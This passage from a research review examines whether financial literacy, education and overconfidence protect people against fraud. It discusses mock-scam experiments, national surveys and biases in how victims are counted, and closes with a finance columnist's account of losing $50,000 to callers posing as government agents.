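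In October and November 2021 the researchers mailed two letters to each person and emailed the 223 people whose addresses they had. A live agent also made two attempts to phone everyone and ask whether a requested change to their account was legitimate. In all, 186 people answered a call and 17 rang the number in the letter or email. The researchers then sorted everyone into three groups by what happened on the phone:

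- **No contact:** 441 people (68.5 percent) neither answered nor called.
- **Skeptical:** 97 people (15.1 percent) spoke to the agent but were suspicious and gave no personal information. Suspicion included refusing to cooperate, asking what the Task Force was, or refusing to let the agent record the call.
- **Converted:** 106 people (16.4 percent) spoke to the agent without suspicion, confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

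Nearly three-quarters of the people who converted gave the agent personal information. They made up about 12 percent of the whole sample, and close to 5 percent of the sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The 16.4 percent conversion rate is a share of everyone the researchers tried to reach. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52 percent converted. Of the 17 people who called the number themselves, 12 converted, a higher rate than among those who answered a call.

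| | No contact | Skeptical | Converted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial literacy (percent correct) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 0.01 |
| Scam awareness (1 to 7, lower is more aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 | under 0.001 |
| Cognition (standard units) | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dementia (percent) | 14.3 | 4.1 | 14.2 | 0.02 |
| Education (years) | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 0.27 |
| Median household income | $35,000–$49,999 | $50,000–$74,999 | $50,000–$74,999 | 0.57 |

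Skeptical people scored about seven percentage points higher on financial literacy than people who converted (95 percent confidence interval, 1 to 13 points). They also had a higher average cognitive score, but that difference was statistically significant only when they were compared with the people the agent never reached. Education and income did not differ significantly between the groups, though the converted group had slightly more schooling than the skeptics.

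The people who never spoke to the agent were the safest, but their financial literacy was similar to that of the people who converted. Some of them probably ignore unknown numbers, while others may have been out or too impaired to respond. Grouping them with the skeptics makes the literacy gap easy to miss, because the people who did not convert averaged about 76 percent overall, only three points above the converted group. Financial literacy was therefore related to how people responded to the agent on the phone, but hardly at all to whether they spoke to the agent in the first place.

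Dementia accounted for part of even that gap. When the researchers left out the 82 people who had it, the skeptics still had the highest average scores for literacy and cognition, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The difference in scam awareness remained, with people who converted less aware of scams than either the skeptics or the people who never spoke to the agent. Awareness may thus make people both less likely to pick up and more suspicious when they do.

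The agent didn't apply the pressure a criminal would, and nobody could have heard of the agency. The researchers think that real impersonators, who use the names of real agencies, would succeed more often. Literacy and awareness might not predict people's responses to a more convincing caller in the same way.

### Three frauds in Japan

A Japanese survey suggests that the value of financial literacy varies even among similar scams. In *Who Is Next?*, Kadoya, Khan and colleagues (2021) used answers from 11,218 people to a 2020 online survey. About 5 percent had experienced at least one of three frauds in the previous three years. In fictitious billing fraud, the target receives an invoice for something they never bought. In loan guarantee fraud, the fraudster promises to secure a loan in return for an upfront fee or bank details. In refund fraud, someone posing as a tax or insurance official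 offers a refund and talks the target through steps at a cash machine that actually send the target's money to the fraudster.

The survey included the three-question finance quiz. After adjustment for age, income, education and other traits, people who got all three questions right had 36 percent lower odds of experiencing billing fraud and 46 percent lower odds of experiencing loan guarantee fraud than people who got every question wrong. There was no significant link with refund fraud, but fewer than 100 people in the sample had experienced it, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half the odds to more than double. The survey therefore can't show whether literacy protects less against a fake official than against billing and loan fraud, as might be expected given that the quiz has no question about how a bank transfer works.

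Kadoya and colleagues also counted people as victims if they encountered the fraud but lost nothing. Their results therefore mix exposure with resistance, which the mock scams kept apart. Less financially literate people might, for example, apply for more loans and so attract more fake lenders. Years of education was not significantly linked to any of the three frauds, but people who said they think carefully before buying anything were less likely to report each of them.

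### Which knowledge predicted resistance

Education weakly predicted resistance to the prize letter, but it had no clear relationship with willingness to buy from deceptive advertisements, with the response to the fake agency or with the frauds in Japan. Numeracy did not consistently protect against any of these. Financial and consumer literacy predicted less interest in dubious products and fewer encounters with billing and loan guarantee fraud. Literacy clearly predicted resistance to the fake agency only when the sample included people with dementia.

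Measures more closely related to fraud gave the most consistent results: awareness of scams for the impersonation calls, and selective skepticism for the advertisements. Some readers of the prize letter recognized that it might be a scam but were still willing to call because they thought a call was harmless. All three mock scams tested resistance only to a fraudster's first approach, not to the weeks of persuasion that may follow.

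## How exposure, reporting and later learning distort the comparison

In the mock scams, researchers chose who received the letter or call, but in real life fraudsters choose their targets and victims choose whether to tell anyone. Financial literacy can therefore make people harder to defraud even when the victims in a survey or case file know more about finance than everyone else.

### How protection can look like risk

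Suppose a town has 1,000 financially literate residents and 1,000 others. Fraudsters reach 60 percent of the literate residents, and 10 percent of those reached lose money. They reach only 20 percent of the others, but 20 percent of those reached lose money.

| | Literate residents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exposed to fraud | 600 | 200 |
| Lose money | 60 | 40 |
| Loss rate in the whole group | 6% | 4% |
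| Loss given exposure | 10% | 20% |

Financially literate residents make up half of the town but 60 percent of its fraud victims. Their knowledge halves their risk once a fraudster reaches them, but fraudsters reach three times as many of them as of other residents, so their overall loss rate is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as high.

Suppose everyone takes the three-question finance quiz, and the literate residents get all three questions right while the others get one right. The victims average 2.2 correct answers and the non-victims 2.0, so the victims appear to know more. But the non-victims who met a fraudster average 2.5, so the victims appear to know less if a researcher compares them only with that group.

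The right comparison depends on the question. If a finance course halved the loss given exposure among the other 1,000 residents and changed nothing else, 20 of them would lose money instead of 40. But the course might also lead them to open brokerage accounts and attend investment seminars. If fraudsters then reached 60 percent of them, 60 would lose money, 20 more than without the course. A gatekeeper who reads an oracle's answers is exposed as part of the job, so the loss given exposure is the relevant figure.

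The example assumes that the researcher knows whom fraudsters contacted, but people can only report the attempts they noticed. Suppose fraudsters contacted 600 people in each group, and 400 of the less literate people ignored the message without realizing what it was. A survey would produce the same table. The true rate of loss given exposure among the less literate would be 40 out of 600, or 6.7 percent, lower than the 10 percent among the literate. Splitting fraud into stages therefore helps only if people in both groups notice attempts about equally well.

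Better recognition of fraud probably doesn't explain why financially literate people report less of it. Engels, Kumar and Philip (2019), in *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection*, found that Americans whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud. *Financial literacy and fraud vulnerability in digital finance* (2026), which analyzed a large US survey from 2024, found that more literate people were more aware of attempted scams but less likely to have experienced fraud. People who are good at recognizing fraud should report more of it, so the survey may, if anything, understate how much safer the literate respondents were.

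### One Chinese survey, three conclusions

Three teams used the China Household Finance Survey, a large national survey, and came to different conclusions about financial literacy and fraud. Wei, Peng and Wu (2021), in *Financial literacy and fraud detection*, concluded that more financially literate people are better at detecting fraud. Fan and Yu (2022) found that more literate people are more likely to encounter fraud and, once they have, more likely to lose money. According to *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare*, Du and Chen (2023) found that the least and most literate people lose money more often than those in between.

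Wei and colleagues may not disagree with Fan and Yu about the first stage. When someone reports encountering a fraud, one researcher can take it as a sign that the person is good at spotting fraud, and another as a sign that fraudsters target that person. In a table of earlier studies in *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)*, Rey-Ares and colleagues (2024) group Wei and colleagues' detection measure with the measures of exposure.

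The disagreement about losses is harder to explain away. Of the 37,261 adults Fan and Yu studied, a little over half (20,433) had encountered a fraud, and about 7 percent of those had lost money. If less literate people overlook many harmless attempts, the survey should overstate how often they lose money once exposed, making literacy look protective. Fan and Yu found the opposite, so their result is some of the better evidence that literacy doesn't protect people.

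The finding still has at least two other possible explanations. A literate person who loses money may be more likely to realize that the cause was fraud and not just a bad investment. Fan and Yu also recorded exposure only as yes or no, so someone approached once counts the same as someone approached fifty times. A person who faces three attempts, each with a 4 percent risk, has an 11.5 percent chance of losing money, compared with 8 percent for someone who is twice as easy to fool but faces only one attempt.

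Education followed a different pattern from literacy in the same data. People with less education were less likely to encounter fraud but more likely to lose money when they did, as in the invented town. The same was true of people with lower incomes, people with more debt and rural residents. Rey-Ares and colleagues cite Fan and Yu for the view that better-educated people become victims more often, but Fan and Yu report the reverse among people who have encountered fraud.

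In *Understanding aging and consumer fraud victimization in the Chinese context*, Fan and Yu (2021) found that people aged 75 and over were less likely than younger people to encounter fraud but significantly more likely to lose money once they had. People aged 65 to 74 encountered fraud about as often as younger people and were also more likely to lose money. Both older groups had a higher overall risk because their greater risk of loss outweighed any difference in exposure.

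The U-shape that Du and Chen found could come from the same two stages. Suppose fraudsters reach 40, 50 and 70 percent of people with low, middling and high literacy, and 15, 8 and 8 percent of those reached lose money. The overall loss rates are then 6, 4 and 5.6 percent. In this example, people with middling literacy are about half as likely as those with low literacy to lose money once reached, while highly literate people lose more often than the middle group only because fraudsters reach more of them. Other combinations would also produce a U, so the shape alone can't show whether highly literate people are any easier to fool.

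### Spain and the meaning of "victim"

Rey-Ares and colleagues applied the same two stages to 6,207 people aged 18 to 80 in a survey by the Bank of Spain and the country's securities regulator. The interviews took place in late 2016 and early 2017 and included a four-question finance quiz. People with higher scores were more likely to report receiving a fraudulent email asking about their finances in the previous two years. Near the average, each extra correct answer raised the probability of reporting one by roughly 1.6 percentage points. People who rated their own knowledge highly also reported more of these emails.

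Only 7.7 percent of the sample reported receiving a phishing email in two years. This probably reflects how many people recognized and remembered one, since it seems too low to be the share who received one. The researchers had predicted no link between financial knowledge and exposure, because fraudsters can't see a stranger's score on a financial knowledge quiz, but they found one. They suggest that people with little financial knowledge may be unable to identify phishing emails, which would explain the link without any targeting.

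Neither quiz scores nor self-ratings of financial literacy were significantly linked to victimization. But the survey counted people as victims if someone else had used their bank account or card number to make an unauthorized payment, which 2.3 percent reported. A thief can do this without the owner's cooperation, for example with a card number stolen in a data breach at a shop. Knowing about inflation and diversification doesn't prevent that, so the study doesn't test whether financially literate people are harder to persuade.

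The victimization analysis also covered people with accounts or other financial products, whether or not they had received a fraudulent email. When the researchers added email exposure to the model, the link between literacy and victimization was still close to zero. Within the margin of error, each correct answer on the literacy questions could raise or lower the risk by up to about a fifth.

The clearest predictor was the number of financial products a person owned, such as credit cards, loans and pension plans. People with more products reported more fraudulent emails and more unauthorized payments, even after adjustment for income. Each extra account gives thieves another target and the owner more to monitor. People with the highest level of education also reported somewhat more unauthorized payments, though the evidence was weak. Perhaps they check their statements more carefully, or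 use their cards in more places.

### When everyone in the sample has met a scam

Researchers can deal with differences in exposure by studying only people who have encountered a scam, as in the Better Business Bureau survey behind *Exposed to Scams*. Those with low financial literacy were more likely to have lost money, according to FINRA's *New Fraud Research*, the 2019 announcement of the results. We would expect this if literacy protects people once a fraudster reaches them.

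DeLiema, Li and colleagues later divided the frauds by type in *Does One Size Fit All?* (2022), using responses from 1,375 people who had reported scams to the Bureau. "Opportunity-based" scams promise something good, such as a prize, a job or a high return. People who had been to college were more likely to lose money to these scams, as were men and people with higher incomes. People with higher financial literacy were less likely to.

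Education and financial literacy can have opposite associations with fraud, even though graduates do better on finance quizzes. Among people with the same education, those who know more about finance may be more suspicious of a guaranteed return. Graduates may also have more savings to invest, or more confidence in their own judgment, than non-graduates with the same quiz scores. The brief doesn't establish which explanation is right, but the result is a good reason not to use a degree as a stand-in for financial knowledge.

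People who had attended college were, by contrast, less likely to respond to phishing, but too few people lost money to it for the researchers to study losses. The paper is inconsistent about scams that use threats, such as a fake demand for unpaid tax. Financially literate people were less likely to lose money to these scams according to the findings section and summary table, but literacy did not protect people against them according to the discussion section. The evidence for protection is therefore clearer for opportunity scams, which accounted for fewer than 400 reports, about 27 percent of the total.

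Everyone in this sample had encountered a scam, but everyone had also chosen to report it. That choice can create a link between education and loss that doesn't exist among all the people fraudsters contact. Suppose 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates receive the same offer, and 100 people in each group lose money. In each group, 5 percent of those who lose nothing file a complaint, or 45 people. Among those who lose money, 20 percent of graduates complain but only 10 percent of non-graduates. The complaints would then show losses for 20 of 65 graduates (31 percent) and 10 of 55 non-graduates (18 percent), even though both groups lost money at the same rate.

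The complaint file now contains 65 graduates, 20 of whom lost money (31 percent), and 55 non-graduates, 10 of whom lost money (18 percent). Graduates look much easier to defraud, although the true rate is 10 percent in both groups. Similar differences in reporting could explain the college result. They explain the literacy result less convincingly, because literate victims would have to be *less* willing to complain than other victims.

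### Which losses come to light

Victims are more likely to report larger losses to federal authorities, according to Gallup. The FTC or another federal authority received reports of 3 percent of scams that cost under $125, 11 percent of those that cost between $125 and $1,999, and 20 percent of those that cost $2,000 or more. Federal files therefore overrepresent people with large losses. The exact rates are uncertain, since only 59 respondents described a scam that someone had reported to these authorities.

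Investment fraud victims tend to lose large sums, and people with more money have more to lose. A sample from official files will therefore include too many wealthy victims, who are often well educated. Among people who described an unreported scam to Gallup, 58 percent said that not knowing where to report it was a factor. Educated people may find the right agency more easily, though Gallup doesn't break this figure down by education.

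*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* adds that poorer people may report fraud less often because they trust the police and other public institutions less. The review also notes that some victims refuse to believe a crime took place, even when the police or their family show them clear evidence. These victims will not appear in complaint files, and they will answer "no" to survey questions about whether anyone has defrauded them.

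Age appears to have a different effect depending on whether researchers use surveys or fraudsters' own records. In surveys, older adults usually report fewer frauds than younger adults. But the review describes a 2024 study by DeLiema and colleagues that used four databases of victims' payments, which federal investigators had seized from mail fraud operations. These records don't depend on victims admitting a loss. In them, the odds that a victim would respond to another scam rose with age, even after controlling for the number of earlier payments. The two kinds of study cover different frauds, so reporting may not explain the whole difference. The apparent effect of education could also depend on which kind of data researchers use.

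### Victims without a comparison group

Studying only victims can overstate the risk to educated people. In September 2026 the Indian university IIT Madras announced a study of financial cybercrime in which the victims were often highly educated professionals. Senjo (2026) reports in *Can top professionals fall for cyber fraud?*, based on the university's press release, that they included bankers, doctors, IT professionals and people with cybersecurity certifications. Some lost more than 10 million rupees. The researchers concluded that high digital literacy does not necessarily protect people from cyber fraud.

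That conclusion is reasonable, since one certified victim is enough to show that certification doesn't make people immune. But the list of professions can't show whether professionals are more or less likely than other people to lose money. Determining that would also require knowing how many professionals the fraudsters approached.

Suppose 60 out of 100 victims are professionals. If professionals are also 60 percent of the people whom fraudsters approach, they are as likely to lose money as everyone else approached. If they are 80 percent, everyone else is about 2.7 times as likely to lose money. If they are 30 percent, professionals are 3.5 times as likely to lose money. We can't tell which case is true from the victim count alone. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal in India, because bankers and doctors are a small share of the population but probably a much larger share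 of those with savings worth stealing.

Gallup's US survey includes both victims and non-victims and doesn't depend on official reports. Adults without a bachelor's degree were more likely than graduates to say a scammer had deceived them out of money in 2025. People with lower incomes also reported this more often. Gallup says differences like these are statistically significant, but that demographic traits are generally a poor predictor of who becomes a victim.

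Gallup also interviewed some of the victims at length. One was an accountant whose workplace requires a second person to confirm the details by phone before a wire transfer. She lost money to a fake advertisement on social media and told the interviewer that "everybody is susceptible". Another was studying cybersecurity when a fraudulent seller on social media took his money. A collection of such interviews would closely resemble the IIT Madras findings, even though graduates in the full survey had lost money less often than other people.

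The survey contradicts the idea that degrees make people more vulnerable to scams in general, but it covers a different mix of frauds from the studies of investment victims. The median loss was $500, and the most common starting point was a purchase on a website. Gallup excluded identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless someone had personally tricked the victim, which is nearly the reverse of the Spanish definition. Educated people could easily have more unauthorized card payments but fall for fewer fake shops.

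Gallup doesn't report how often fraudsters contacted people at each level of education. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* describes a Dutch survey of nearly 3,000 people, by Koning and colleagues (2024), in which better-educated people were more exposed to six kinds of fraud, including investment fraud, prize fraud and phishing. If American graduates also encounter more fraud, they resist it even better than their lower loss rate suggests. But this inference combines surveys from two countries, and the better-educated Dutch respondents may have noticed more attempts rather than received more.

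### Learning after a loss

Victims can also learn about finance after a fraud, which may have raised their scores in the 2006 survey. Even a little learning could mislead a researcher. If victims and non-victims started with the same average score on a three-question quiz, and one victim in four then learned the answer to one more question, the victims would average a quarter of a point higher. That is a bigger gap than the one in the invented town.

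Financial well-being scores measured after a fraud may reflect the loss. *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* cites a survey of more than 4,000 Americans in which fraud victims scored 8.7 percent lower on financial well-being than other people. Losing money may have lowered their scores, or people in financial trouble may be more willing to take a chance on a dubious offer. Both may be true, and a single survey isn't enough to separate the two effects.

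The Health and Retirement Study interviews the same people repeatedly, so for some traits it can separate what people had before a fraud from what they learned afterwards. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* reports on 1,268 participants who were asked in 2016 about fraud in the previous five years. It takes their education, wealth and cognitive ability from the 2010 interview, before those frauds. But the finance quiz was new in 2016 and was part of the same interview as the fraud questions. The paper therefore accounts for later learning in its results on education but not in those on financial literacy.

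Each extra year of education raised the chance of reporting account misuse by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 29.5 percent. Learning after the fraud can't explain this. More educated people may be better at noticing misuse, since the question covered failed attempts to use someone's account as well as successful ones. People who rated their own financial knowledge highly also reported more account misuse, and the researchers suggest that they may monitor their accounts more closely. Education had no significant link with prize fraud or investment fraud as a whole.

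People with more savings and investments in 2010 were more likely to report investment fraud in 2016, by about 0.17 percentage points for every extra $100,000. Because the wealth came first, this supports the idea that money attracts fraudsters or exposes people to more offers. The effect is small compared with the overall investment fraud rate of 4.9 percent.

The estimated effect of financial literacy on investment fraud overall was almost exactly zero. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.3 percentage points per correct answer to a rise of the same size, so each correct answer could still raise or lower a person's risk by about a quarter. The overall estimate may also combine opposite effects. People with higher scores were slightly less likely to have invested after a call or email from a stranger, but slightly more likely to have invested after a seminar with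 a free meal. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The researchers counted both of these as investment fraud, along with investing in penny stocks or in oil and gas exploration. More than half of the people they classed as investment fraud victims had invested after a free-meal seminar. These seminars are a common setting for fraud, but someone can buy an overpriced annuity at one without anybody lying to them. Participants with higher cognitive scores in 2010 were also more likely to have invested this way. Capable, financially literate people may invest more and so do more of the things on the researchers' list.

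Apart from an item about recommendations from friends, relatives and advisers, only one question was directly about whether people had put money into a fraudulent investment. About a dozen people said yes. Each additional year of schooling was associated with a statistically significant increase of only about 0.01 percentage points in the likelihood of saying yes. With so few cases, this is weak evidence about whether education makes people more vulnerable.

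### How a 2026 review reads the evidence

*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* reviews studies with conflicting results on education. In some, educated people were less interested in fraudulent offers, and in others, including the experiment with the fake government agency, education made no difference. The review gives more weight to studies in which educated people fared worse, including a survey of nearly 30,000 Europeans and an experiment in which less educated people were better at detecting phishing emails. It warns that the literature is hard to summarize, but reports "enough and growing evidence" that highly educated people are more likely to fall for scams. It suggests that this is because fraudsters target the wealthy and education makes people overconfident.

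The conclusion goes further than the studies justify. The review bases it partly on the Dutch survey, which found more *exposure* among educated people, and on a French report about who was most likely to "experience" a scam, which need not mean losing money. The review's first explanation is that fraudsters target people with more money, but this would also raise exposure without making anyone easier to fool. The phishing experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled what people saw. The review is also wrong in the other direction when it lists Mueller and colleagues among the studies in which educated people were less susceptible, since the correlation in their experiment was only 0.04.

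The review finds the evidence on financial literacy just as divided. As evidence that literacy protects people, it cites Wei and colleagues' detection result and experiments by Anderson and by Roth (2024), in which more literate people were less willing to respond to fraudulent offers. As evidence against this, it cites the Spanish study, the work of Fan and Yu, and the Canadian disciplinary cases of Lokanan and Liu. Three other studies found no relationship.

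Simply counting these studies would be misleading. The review describes Lokanan and Liu's study as covering more than 4,500 investors, but their statistical model used only a small fraction of them. It also counts the 2015 experiment by McAlvanah and colleagues against financial literacy because of its numeracy result, although people with higher consumer literacy found the implausible advertisements less credible. The Spanish study measured stolen payments, which scores on a finance quiz could hardly predict. Without these three studies, the review's main evidence that financially literate people lose money more often comes from the China Household Finance Survey, and researchers using its data reached different conclusions.

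## Why people with relevant knowledge still comply

Whatever the true rates, some people who know a lot about money still give it to fraudsters. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* suggests that education makes people overconfident, so they trust their own judgment when they shouldn't. Skilled fraudsters may also be able to stop people from using what they know.

### Overconfidence among investors

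*Overconfident investors are more likely to fall for scams, FINRA study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports the results of a study by Jing Jian Xiao and colleagues, published by the FINRA Foundation in December 2026, that compared what investors thought they knew with what they actually knew. The study used a 2024 survey of 2,861 people with taxable, non-retirement investment accounts, who rated their investment knowledge from 1 to 7 and took a 12-question quiz. The researchers classified people as overconfident if their self-rating was above average but their quiz score was below average, and sorted everyone else into three other groups.

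| Group | Self-rating | Quiz score | Share of sample | Would invest for a guaranteed 25% return | Lost money to an investment scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | High | High | 32% | 45% | 1–3% |
| Underconfident | Low | High | 14% | 46% | 1–3% |
| Self-aware | Low | Low | 30% | 49% | 1–3% |
| Overconfident | High | Low | 25% | 58% | 8% |

In the whole sample, 3.4 percent had lost money to an investment scam, compared with 8 percent of overconfident investors. Overconfident investors were a quarter of the sample, so they made up nearly 60 percent of the victims (0.25 × 8 ÷ 3.4). Overconfidence was still linked to being a victim after the researchers adjusted for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and family income.

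Investors who had low scores but knew that their knowledge was limited lost about as little as the two high-scoring groups. The quiz results alone would have made ignorance itself look dangerous, because the two low-scoring groups together had a loss rate of 4 or 5 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the high scorers.

The study may help explain why so many victims seem knowledgeable, but it doesn't explain why people with real knowledge lose money. The overconfident investors knew less than average, while the competent ones, who were also confident, seldom lost anything. Forty percent of the overconfident investors had a college degree and a third had household incomes of at least $100,000, so an adviser who took their word for how much they knew could easily have thought them sophisticated.

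### Two answers from one study of aging

Researchers using the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of older people in the Chicago area, have reached different conclusions about whether overconfidence is linked to fraud. In *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* (2014), Gamble and colleagues found that people who were overconfident about their financial knowledge were more likely to be fraud victims. In *Does Overconfidence Increase Financial Risk Taking in Older Age?* (2020), Samanez-Larkin, Mottola and colleagues found no consistent link between overconfidence and either fraud victimization or susceptibility to scams.

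The 2020 analysis covered more than 1,200 people aged 58 to 101. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting each person's financial literacy score from their confidence rating. Overconfident people were more willing to take financial risks, although overconfidence explained only about 6 percent of the variation in that willingness. The pattern was the same among people with mild cognitive impairment. Gamble and colleagues found that fraud victims became more willing to take risks relative to similar non-victims, so some of the risk-taking that researchers see in victims may be a result of the fraud rather than a cause.

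A sample of this size probably contains few fraud victims, so a modest effect could easily appear in one analysis and not in another. Measuring overconfidence as confidence minus financial literacy also makes any result hard to interpret. If confidence is uncorrelated with losing money to fraud, literacy has a correlation of −0.1 with it, and confidence and literacy have a correlation of 0.5, then confidence minus literacy, with both in standard units, will have a correlation of +0.1 with losing money. Overconfidence would look risky even though the whole effect came from low literacy. Xiao and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they could compare confident and unconfident people who had all scored below average.

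Researchers can also look for overconfidence by separating wrong answers on a quiz from "don't know" answers. Liang (2024), in *Investment illiteracy and behavioral biases in trading*, mentions a 2023 study by Cucinelli and Soana that did this with fraud victims and suggested that overconfident people are easier to deceive. Anderson's advertising study fits with this, since people who answered "don't know" resisted dubious products at least as well as people who answered correctly.

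### Whether confidence causes the losses

The overconfident investors were 9 to 13 percentage points more likely than the other groups to be willing to accept an offer of a guaranteed 25 percent return, but they had lost money at three to eight times the others' rate. If willingness to accept that offer is a fair test of judgment, poor judgment is unlikely to explain the whole difference in loss rates.

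Overconfident investors may also meet more fraudsters. Thirty-nine percent of them traded options (contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price), compared with 22 percent of the sample, and people who look for risky investments will probably find more fake ones. InvestmentNews' *Despite doing their own research* (2026) covers another FINRA Foundation brief based on the same survey, which found that investors who used social media or followed financial influencers were significantly more likely to fall victim to investment fraud. The article suggests that overconfidence, not a lack of research, may be the reason, but these investors may also see more fraudulent offers.

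Younger Americans are more confident than older ones that they can spot a scam, but they report more financial losses and more investment fraud (Diamant, 2026, *Americans see fraud everywhere*). Overconfident investors in the December study were also relatively young, but age can't fully explain their losses because the researchers adjusted for it.

Some of the link between overconfidence and fraud losses may come from careless answers. A person who clicks through an online survey without reading it, choosing high ratings and "yes" each time, will rate their knowledge highly and do badly on the quiz, so they will be classed as overconfident. They will also report trading options, checking their adviser's background, worrying about fraud and losing money to it, all of which were more common in the overconfident group. Because real losses are rare, a few such people could raise the group's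 loss rate substantially. If 5 percent of the overconfident group answered this way, they would account for more than half of its 8 percent loss rate.

Half of the overconfident investors said they worried about losing money to investment fraud, compared with 37 percent of the whole sample. Even if every fraud victim in that group worried, about 46 percent of the non-victims must have worried too. Worry doesn't necessarily lead people to learn more. Fontes and colleagues found that most consumers worried about losing money to fraud, but only 12 percent actively looked for information about it.

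Anderson's study is better evidence that overconfidence affects judgment, because everyone saw the same kind of advertisements, so differences in exposure can't explain the result. The people who most overestimated their rank on the number questions were more than twice as likely as accurate judges to be very interested in a dubious product. But people who overrate themselves may also be more optimistic or impulsive. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would have to raise or lower it at random and then show people a fraudulent offer. Overconfidence probably contributes to some losses, but these studies can't show how many.

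### Careful thought, quick judgment and emotion

Fraudsters might also overcome people's knowledge by keeping them from thinking. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, describes two ways a message can persuade someone. On the *central route*, people weigh the arguments. On the *peripheral route*, they rely on cues such as an impressive title, a familiar logo or the sheer number of reasons. People are more likely to take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think the message through.

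In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman gave students arguments for a new exam that would be required for graduation. Some students believed the exam might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years away. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who might have to take the exam, while the expertise of the source mattered more to those who wouldn't.

In this model, knowledge protects people by helping them judge arguments. It helps much less when they are too frightened, excited or rushed to do so. A compliance officer who would spot the flaws in a bogus prospectus at work might therefore do no better than anyone else when a scammer calls about an arrest warrant.

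In *Emotional arousal may increase susceptibility to fraud in older and younger adults* (2018), Kircanski and colleagues randomly assigned people aged 30 to 40 and people aged 65 to 85 to a laboratory task designed to produce strong positive emotion, strong negative emotion or neither. Participants then looked at misleading advertisements and said how likely they were to buy the products. Strong emotion of either kind increased people's intention to buy, by about the same amount in both age groups.

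That result applies to participants who felt the emotion the task was meant to produce. The effect was weaker among the rest, and excluding them loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who react strongly to a laboratory task may differ from others in ways that also affect what they buy. The experiment makes it plausible that excitement and fear both help a fraudster, but a general rise in willingness to buy doesn't show that emotion cancels the advantage of knowing more.

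### Victims who thought hard about the offer

*The psychology of scams* (2009), a report by University of Exeter psychologists for the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK consumer protection agency, found that victims reported putting more effort into analyzing scam offers than non-victims did. The researchers had expected the opposite.

The researchers carried out four studies. They interviewed 30 people, 25 of whom had lost money to a scam, and used software to analyze the wording of 583 scam letters, emails and web pages. They surveyed the public with questionnaires and mailed people a simulated prize draw. They point out that the interviews, the text analysis and the comparisons between victims and non-victims can't establish cause and effect.

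The result about effort may reflect the behaviour of non-victims more than that of victims, since many non-victims throw a scam letter away after a glance. Suppose 80 out of 100 non-victims give a letter ten seconds, while the other 20 study it for ten minutes and decide it is a fraud. The average is just over two minutes. Victims who studied it for five minutes would have spent more than twice as long as the average non-victim, but half as long as the non-victims who studied it. Victims may also exaggerate how carefully they thought, because people dislike admitting they were hasty.

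According to the Office of Fair Trading report, victims often had better than average background knowledge of the subject of the scam. People with experience of genuine lotteries and prize draws seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, and people with some knowledge of investments seemed more likely to fall for investment scams. The researchers suggest that knowledge makes people feel competent, which leads them to lean toward an answer early, look for information that supports it and neglect signs that something is wrong.

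This explanation is plausible, but two of the studies cited for it are weak support. One is Shadel and Pak's work on investment fraud victims, who knew more than the general public but perhaps no more than other investors. The other found that frequent internet users trusted the internet more, which doesn't show that they were defrauded more often. People who enter real prize draws may also receive more fake ones because they end up on more mailing lists.

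Some of the victims had noticed that something was wrong and treated the scam as a long-odds gamble, much like the readers of Wood and colleagues' prize letter who suspected a scam but were willing to call. Others hid what they were doing from family and friends. The researchers suspected that these people half knew it was unwise and feared that someone else would confirm it. More knowledge would not obviously have helped these victims, who already had doubts and went ahead anyway.

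The researchers estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the population is especially vulnerable to scams. These people were unusually open to persuasion, or unusually unselective about whom they let persuade them. They didn't seem to be poor decision-makers in general, and some may have had successful careers.

Excitement may matter less than the appearance of legitimacy. In an earlier Office of Fair Trading survey, 32 percent of people who fell for a scam said they did so because the material looked legitimate and professional. Thirty percent said the scam had caught them off guard, and 13 percent mentioned excitement about a prize or a good deal. These are victims' own explanations, and people find it easier to admit to being fooled by a good imitation than to being greedy. But the Exeter researchers found that appeals to trust and authority were among the most consistent features of scams.

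### How a finance columnist lost $50,000

In New York magazine's *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (2024), the journalist Charlotte Cowles describes how people posing as government agents took her savings. Cowles wrote a financial advice column for the magazine's publication The Cut and had written a weekly column for The New York Times business section. She regularly interviewed financial experts and followed their advice. According to Market Realist's *How a Finance Columnist Fell for an Amazon Scam and Lost $50,000* (2024), she had a little over $80,000 in the bank, including an emergency fund and money for her taxes.

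On October 31, 2023, a woman claiming to be from Amazon phoned Cowles about $8,000 of MacBooks and iPads she had supposedly bought. The woman said this was identity theft and transferred her to a man who claimed to be an FTC investigator. According to Deseret News, he told Cowles that 22 bank accounts in her name had been used to send more than $3 million overseas and that there were warrants for her arrest in Maryland and Texas. He also asked how much money she had.

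He then passed her on to a supposed CIA agent, who said that the government would freeze her assets and that she should withdraw enough cash to live on for a year. She took out $50,000. The agent then told her to give the cash to an undercover colleague and promised her a government check the next day. That evening she put the money in a shoe box and placed it in an SUV outside her home.

Cowles repeatedly checked what the callers told her or questioned it:

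| What she checked or asked | How the callers dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Her Amazon order history, which didn't show the purchases | The buyer had used a business account in her name |
| Her bank accounts and credit cards, which looked normal | Criminals had opened other accounts in her name |
| Who the callers were | They gave badge numbers and recited her Social Security number |
| The FTC's main phone number, which she looked up on its website | The "agent" called her back, apparently from that number |
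| Whether he was faking the number | He said that nobody could fake a government number |
| Whether she could come to his office | He said it was in Langley, where the CIA has its headquarters |
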